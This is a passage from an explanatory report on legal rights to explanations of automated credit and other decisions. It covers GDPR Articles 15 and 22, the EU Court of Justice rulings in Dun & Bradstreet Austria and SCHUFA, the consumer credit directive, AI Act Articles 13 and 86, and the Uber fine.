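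More recent results have varied sharply. The ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported that the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and TransUnion gave relief in less than 2 percent of the complaints they received through the CFPB in 2021, down from 25 percent in 2019. ProPublica (2026) found that Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of such complaints in the customer's favour in 2024 and less than 1 percent in 2025, when the government was cutting back the CFPB. Equifax, which had just agreed to a binding order to improve its handling of disputes, showed no similar drop.

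These percentages need caution because, according to the CFPB, the bureaus have used different definitions of relief, and credit repair firms and AI tools have flooded the system with complaints, more than five million in 2025. The number of complaints that the three bureaus closed with relief actually rose from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025. Still, people's understanding of their credit files can't have changed fast enough to explain such swings at a single company. How the company handles complaints and whether a regulator is watching probably matter more.

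None of these figures compares people who received a good explanation with people who didn't, so they don't measure how much explanations help. But they include cases where a better explanation would have made no difference. ProPublica describes Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado whose credit score fell by about 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. She knew which entry was wrong, and the loan's account manager had confirmed in writing that she wasn't responsible for the debt. After she complained through the CFPB, all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. She sued them in January 2026.

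## How much must be disclosed, and to whom

Rebecca Sheppard knew which entry in her credit file was wrong, but most refused applicants know only the outcome. How much more they can demand to know depends largely on the law. The main law in the EU is the GDPR, and lawyers argued for years about whether it contains a right to an explanation.

### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't mention explanations, though Recital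 71, in the preamble, lists an explanation among the safeguards. Recitals only guide how courts interpret the binding articles.

Three other articles require organisations that make such decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to explain the significance and likely consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Article 15 lets the person ask for this information at any time, including after a refusal.

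In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR does not give people a right to have an individual decision explained. Organisations generally send the notices required by Articles 13 and 14 before making a decision, so the notices can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter and her colleagues thought it required the same general description. They also pointed out that lawmakers had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but left it in the preamble.

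Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it should at least enable them to use their other rights. They also doubted that general and individual explanations differ so much, because someone who has a complete account of a system and their own data can work out their own result. This is true of the scorecard, where a person can work out the score of 35 points from the table and three facts. The argument is less helpful for the 500 trees, because nobody could use a complete account of them, and "we combine 500 decision trees" doesn't explain why any particular person was refused.

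### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU Court of Justice settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract that would have cost ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her as not creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it hadn't already told her. It had told her, among other things, that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in her score. In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court found that CK couldn't tell from this how D&B had arrived at the score.

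That decision became final, but D&B gave CK nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, and the city refused because it thought D&B had already done enough. CK then took the city's refusal to the Vienna Administrative Court. To enforce the order, the judges had to know exactly what D&B owed her, so they appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that D&B had used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
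- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

There was good reason to check, because the score that D&B had shown CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal implied that she couldn't afford ten euros a month. Even a clear explanation of the first score would have described a calculation unrelated to the refusal. The Vienna court feared that the right to information would be worthless if companies could give false answers undetected, and in 2022 it asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

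### Procedure and principles

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the automated process works and its result. The judges relied mainly on the article's purpose, reasoning that people can't effectively use their Article 22 right to contest a decision if they don't understand why it was made. The ruling is much closer to Selbst and Powles's view than to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's.

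The judges also compared translations of the law. The word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and to "relevant" in Romanian, while the English and German words can describe information that is intelligible or has some value. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other, so a company can't pick the one easiest to satisfy.

An organisation has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, adds that they must be able to understand how the organisation used it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, but an organisation can't refuse to explain because its model is complicated.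 For a credit profile, the Court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result, but left them to decide whether that was enough in this case.

The Court gave CK less help with checking the explanation. The GDPR separately entitles people to see their data and check that it is correct. If the assessment used for the refusal differed from the score D&B had shown her, D&B also had to explain how it had arrived at that assessment. But the Court didn't give her a right to see other people's scores.

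An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

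### The expert's list and the scorecard

The Court did not rule on the expert's list item by item. The table compares the list with the Court's answer, using the applicant with 35 points as the example.

| The expert's item | For this applicant | Under the Court's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data used | 2,400 euros, three years, one missed payment | Required |
| Formula | 20 starting points, plus the points for income and address, minus 15 for each missed payment | Not enough alone if it is complex, and not necessarily required in full |
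| Value for each factor | 24, 6 and −15 | Not mentioned, but a simple way to show how the lender used the data |
| Intervals | Ten years or more at an address always bring 20 points | Not mentioned, but important for anyone who plans to wait for more points |
| Other people's scores | Totals from the six months before and after | For an authority or court to decide if they contain other people's data or trade secrets |

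The list omits the threshold, perhaps because the dispute was about D&B's score rather than the phone company's rule for using it. A counterfactual about the decision fills this gap because it reflects the threshold without stating it.

The first lender could fit the whole calculation into a letter:

> Everyone starts with 20 points. We added 24 for your income of 2,400 euros and 6 for three years at your address, and took off 15 for one missed payment. That makes 35, and we require 50. Without the missed payment, you would have received the loan.

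This explanation is about fifty words long, and it would be hard to dispute that it is concise and intelligible. The Court ruled out complex formulas as explanations, but a sum of four numbers that comes to 35 is not complex. A lender that wanted to keep its point values secret could instead list the three facts, say which counted against the applicant, and add the counterfactual. This would probably also satisfy the Court, but the applicant couldn't check the addition.

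The competitor has a harder task. Sending all 500 trees would fail for the same reason as sending a complex formula. A simple formula from LIME would come from a second model, but the Court asked for the principles "actually applied". The word "actually" arguably makes fidelity a legal requirement. A counterfactual checked against the trees is safer, but the letter should also list the other data the trees used.

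The other people's scores would help only if they came with some of the underlying data. Suppose the list showed another applicant with the same income, the same three years and one missed payment, but a score of 45. Then either one of the two scores is wrong or the lender used a rule it hasn't disclosed.

### When the score is the decision

CK sought her explanation from D&B, although D&B had only calculated a score and the phone company had refused the contract. The Court of Justice had paused her case until it decided *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which also concerned a score that one company calculated and another used. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had told a woman who was refused a loan her score and broadly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only informs the banks, which make the decisions.

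In December 2023, the judges held that calculating a score can be an automated decision under Article 22. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), this applies when the company that uses the score "draws strongly" on it. If calculating the score did not count as a decision, the borrower could be left without an explanation, because the bank would have to give one but might not know how the bureau had calculated the score, while the bureau would know but have no duty to explain.

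If the competitor bought its scores from an agency and refused everyone below a fixed number, the applicant could demand an explanation from the agency. The score would probably not count as the decision if a loan officer seriously considered it together with a job contract and three years of bank statements. Many cases fall between these two, and "strongly" is too vague to settle them. An agency also can't easily tell how much weight each customer gives the score.

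### Loans since November 2026

The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of a decision's logic only if the decision is solely automated, so a lender can try to avoid this requirement by adding a human. The EU's new consumer credit directive (2023/2225), whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, makes this harder. Article 18(8) gives consumers rights whenever their creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision.

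The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also state their point of view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that turns a consumer down must tell them about the automated processing and how to contest the result.

For the applicant with 35 points, this is probably the most useful of the European rules. It applies to the hand-made scorecard as well as to the 500 trees, and the lender can't avoid it by having an employee click "refuse". But the directive generally covers only loans of up to 100,000 euros, and the national laws that implement it may differ. CK would probably have had no rights under it, because it excludes contracts for continuing services that customers pay for in instalments.

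### Two rights in the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to give them instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions also cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people, and any technical features that help to explain its output. The deployer's staff therefore need to understand what a score means, but don't need to be able to follow how the model produces it. A loan applicant has no right to these instructions. If the lender built the system itself, it is both provider and deployer, and may never share the information outside the company.

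The European Commission's *Article 86* lets affected people obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation covers the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes credit scoring and recruitment tools, but the right doesn't extend to its critical infrastructure systems. Recital 171, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to decisions "based mainly" on the output, so the right may apply even when a human took a real part in the decision.

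Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It may therefore add little for consumer loans, which the GDPR and the credit directive already cover. It should matter more in hiring. If a manager reads an application alongside a tool's score and then rejects the candidate, the decision isn't solely automated, and the candidate has no equivalent of the credit directive to rely on.

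In July 2026, the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws, the regulation defers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Lawmakers gave late technical standards and missing national authorities as reasons. Those sections include Article 13, so providers of these systems don't have to follow it yet. The regulation didn't defer Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. That article has applied since 2 August 2026 under the general rule in Article 113, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date.

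The right to an explanation under Article 86 may not be usable yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines when a system listed in Annex III is high-risk, has been deferred. A lawyer could argue that Article 86 already applies to credit scoring because Annex III names it and Article 86 requires nothing else.

The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. For high-risk systems that are on the market before the deferred rules start to apply, the AI Act applies to "operators", which include deployers, only if the design changes significantly after that date. On this wording, a competitor that uses its 500 trees today owes nobody an explanation under Article 86, and still wouldn't in 2028 if it kept the same design. The preamble extends the exemption to further copies of the same type and model. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply even if their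 design doesn't change, and they have until 2 August 2030. Lenders that retrain their models every few months will also want to know when a change counts as significant.

The European Commission hasn't resolved this. Its page on Article 86 gives no start date. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives December 2027 as the start date for the duties on Annex III systems, but still limits the exemption for older systems to those from before 2 August 2026, the cut-off that the amendment replaced. Article 86 seems to be formally in force but probably gives the applicant nothing yet.

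| Rule | Who informs whom | Which decisions | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation that made the decision or a decisive score informs the affected person, on request | Solely automated, with significant effects | Applies since 2018 |
| Credit directive, Article 18(8) | The lender informs the consumer, on request | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | Applies since 20 November 2026, through national laws |
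| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider informs the deployer | All uses of a high-risk system | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer informs the affected person, on request | Based on the output of most Annex III systems | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect for existing systems |

### Guidance and enforcement

Companies have little official guidance on how to write these explanations. The amended AI Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 13 and other topics, but the list doesn't include Article 86. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems are high-risk, and only a few countries had officially told it which authority to contact about the Act. At the national level, the *Enlightenment 4.0 Business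 manual* (2025), written for Austria's Sozialministerium, is a guide to Article 86 for businesses, and the law firm CMS reports that the Dutch data protection authority plans further guidance on the right to explanation.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. A lender could then automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could make it. Another proposed change would let organisations refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than data protection. Lenders might try to use this against applicants who want to fight a refusal, although the GDPR gives people the right to contest automated decisions. The AI Act amendments from the same package are already law, but Rijo, writing in October 2026, still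 describes the original Article 22 as the rule in force. The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 and, since February 2026, has generally permitted significant automated decisions with safeguards, except those that use sensitive data such as health records.

Fines under the existing law have grown. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says that Uber automatically blocked drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers rated them poorly, and didn't tell drivers enough about these decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the French authority CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch regulators found no human intervention at all. Uber had already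 been fined 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers.

Uber has appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes a spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said that the company's policies include human reviews. Even if the fine stands, it won't clarify how good an explanation has to be, because the main violation was leaving humans out of the decisions. CK's case is more informative on that point, but it also shows how slowly the right works. More than five years passed between her victory in Vienna and the judgment that clarified what she was entitled to. Lower courts may now be faster. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

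### Four reasons to withhold

Companies most often invoke *trade secrets* to limit disclosure. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it is valuable because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lender may have spent years collecting the repayment data behind its 15 points, and a rival that copied the table would benefit without doing that work.

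But an explanation of one decision usually reveals much less than the table does. An applicant who learns that an income of 3,900 euros would have been just enough, and that a clean record would also have been enough, can conclude that a missed payment counts at least as much as 1,500 euros of monthly income. Hundreds of applicants who shared their letters could reconstruct more. SCHUFA, which fought a borrower in court over its factors and weights, now advertises a fully transparent score, so secrecy can't be essential to every scoring business. A small lender has less data and a weaker position in the market, so the same openness might still harm it.

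Sending disputed information to an authority or a court is a sensible compromise, and it prevents a company from settling the matter just by claiming a trade secret. But the applicant can't argue about a rule they aren't allowed to see, and has to rely on an official who may never have examined a scoring model.

The risk of *gaming* is a stronger argument for secrecy about some inputs than about others. An applicant with an income of 2,400 euros, one year at their address and no missed payments has 20 + 24 + 2 = 46 points. If they knew the table, they could claim three years at their address and get the loan with 50. The lender can prevent this by asking for proof of address, and can check income and missed payments in similar ways. Secrecy is a poor substitute for checking, because some applicants will lie about their address anyway.

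People who truthfully change an input without becoming better borrowers are harder to deal with. An applicant might turn down a better job in another city to keep the points they get for their current address, which would help neither them nor the lender. By Rudin's standard for a well-designed score, the problem is the rule rather than its publication.

The argument against full disclosure is strongest for fraud detection. If Uber published the exact signals that trigger a suspension, dishonest drivers would avoid them. But an innocent driver still needs to know what the accusation is. A company could tell the driver which trips looked suspicious, so that the driver can explain them, and disclose the detection rule only to the authority.

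*Privacy* is a reason to withhold information about other customers. The expert's list of a year's scores could expose them if it included enough data to be useful. So could an explanation by comparison. If the lender tells the applicant that a neighbour with the same income got a loan because the neighbour had never missed a payment, it discloses the neighbour's financial history. Privacy is hardly a reason to withhold the applicant's own data, and it does not stop a lender from publishing averages for large groups.

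The fourth reason is *overload*. The Court accepted a version of it when it rejected complex formulas, and the experiment with apartment prices supports it, since the longer formula didn't help people. But overload is a poor reason to refuse a longer explanation to someone who asks for it, because a company can give a short one first. CK may not have been able to use D&B's formula, but her lawyer could have hired someone who could. The judgment protects applicants from incomprehensible answers, but doesn't make clear whether they are entitled to the full formula if they want it. Companies could use the demand for concise explanations to withhold details they would rather not defend.

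### The case for access

BEUC, an association of European consumer organisations, makes the opposite case in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that people can't detect errors, recognise discrimination or decide whether to complain unless they know how a company reached its decision. It wants deployers to explain decisions without being asked. A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation would have to say why within a short, fixed time. BEUC also expects companies to avoid criteria they would be embarrassed to disclose, as US credit notices may already have led lenders to do.

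The argument from complaints is convincing, because a right to complain is of little use to someone who doesn't know what happened, and a company that must justify its silence can't just ignore a letter. BEUC cites another judgment of the Court of Justice, *Ligue des droits humains*, about a man who couldn't find out why the police had kept him from taking part in a public event. The Court held that people need enough of the relevant facts to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. Sending explanations automatically also makes sense where they cost almost nothing, because few people will ask for something they have never heard of.

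BEUC is less convincing when it expects explanations to reveal breaches of the AI Act, such as biased training data or missing human oversight. A deployer is unlikely to volunteer that it broke the law, so authorities and auditors will still have to find such breaches. BEUC also relies on the Court's reading of the GDPR to interpret Article 86, arguing that the two laws use the same wording. Both use the word "meaningful", but Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and doesn't mention the logic. A court might still read the two alike, since both rights are meant to let people defend themselves.

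Much of the conflict over disclosure disappears once we ask who should receive the information. An applicant needs the facts in their own file, the reasons that decided their case and a way to respond. An auditor needs almost everything, but can keep it confidential. The general public needs to know that the system exists, what it is for and what kinds of data it uses, but has little use for individual scores. Disagreement remains over whether to disclose the points and the threshold. Some applicants could use them to check a decision, while some lenders have legitimate reasons to keep them secret.

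The table applies this to the first lender and shows what each term implies under the working definitions used here. The law may require more or less.

| Term | Whom it serves | What the lender hands over | What may stay confidential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Anyone with access | A general description of the system, its purpose, its data and who is responsible for it | Points, threshold, applicants' files |
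| Interpretability | Developers, expert users, examiners | The whole table of points, with definitions of the inputs | Threshold, past borrowers' records |
| Explainability | Staff, applicants | An account of this refusal, such as the effect of the missed payment | Exact points, rules that did not affect the case |
| Intelligibility | The audience that the lender names | The same account in words that this audience has been shown to understand | Details this audience does not need |
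| Simulability | Developers, examiners, sometimes applicants | Every rule needed to calculate 35 points | Threshold, reasons for the points |
| Fidelity | Everyone who relies on an explanation | Proof that the explanation matches the scorecard, such as a rerun without the missed payment | The scorecard, if an independent examiner does the check |
| Justification | Applicants, courts | Evidence that missed payments predict default, and the reason for requiring 50 points | Individual borrowers' records, rules that did not affect the case |
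| Traceability | Auditors, investigators | The log of the data, the version of the table, the threshold and the human steps | The whole log, from the public |
| Auditability | Auditors, regulators, courts | Almost everything, under a duty of confidentiality | Almost nothing from the auditor, almost everything from the public |
| Testability | Developers, auditors, regulators | A pass mark, a way to run test cases, and the results | The table, if the tests need only inputs and outputs |
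| Contestability | Applicants | The data in the file, the reasons for the refusal, and access to a reviewer who can reverse it | Other people's files, rules that did not affect the case |
| Recourse | Applicants | Changes that would lead to approval, and how long the offer holds | The rest of the table |
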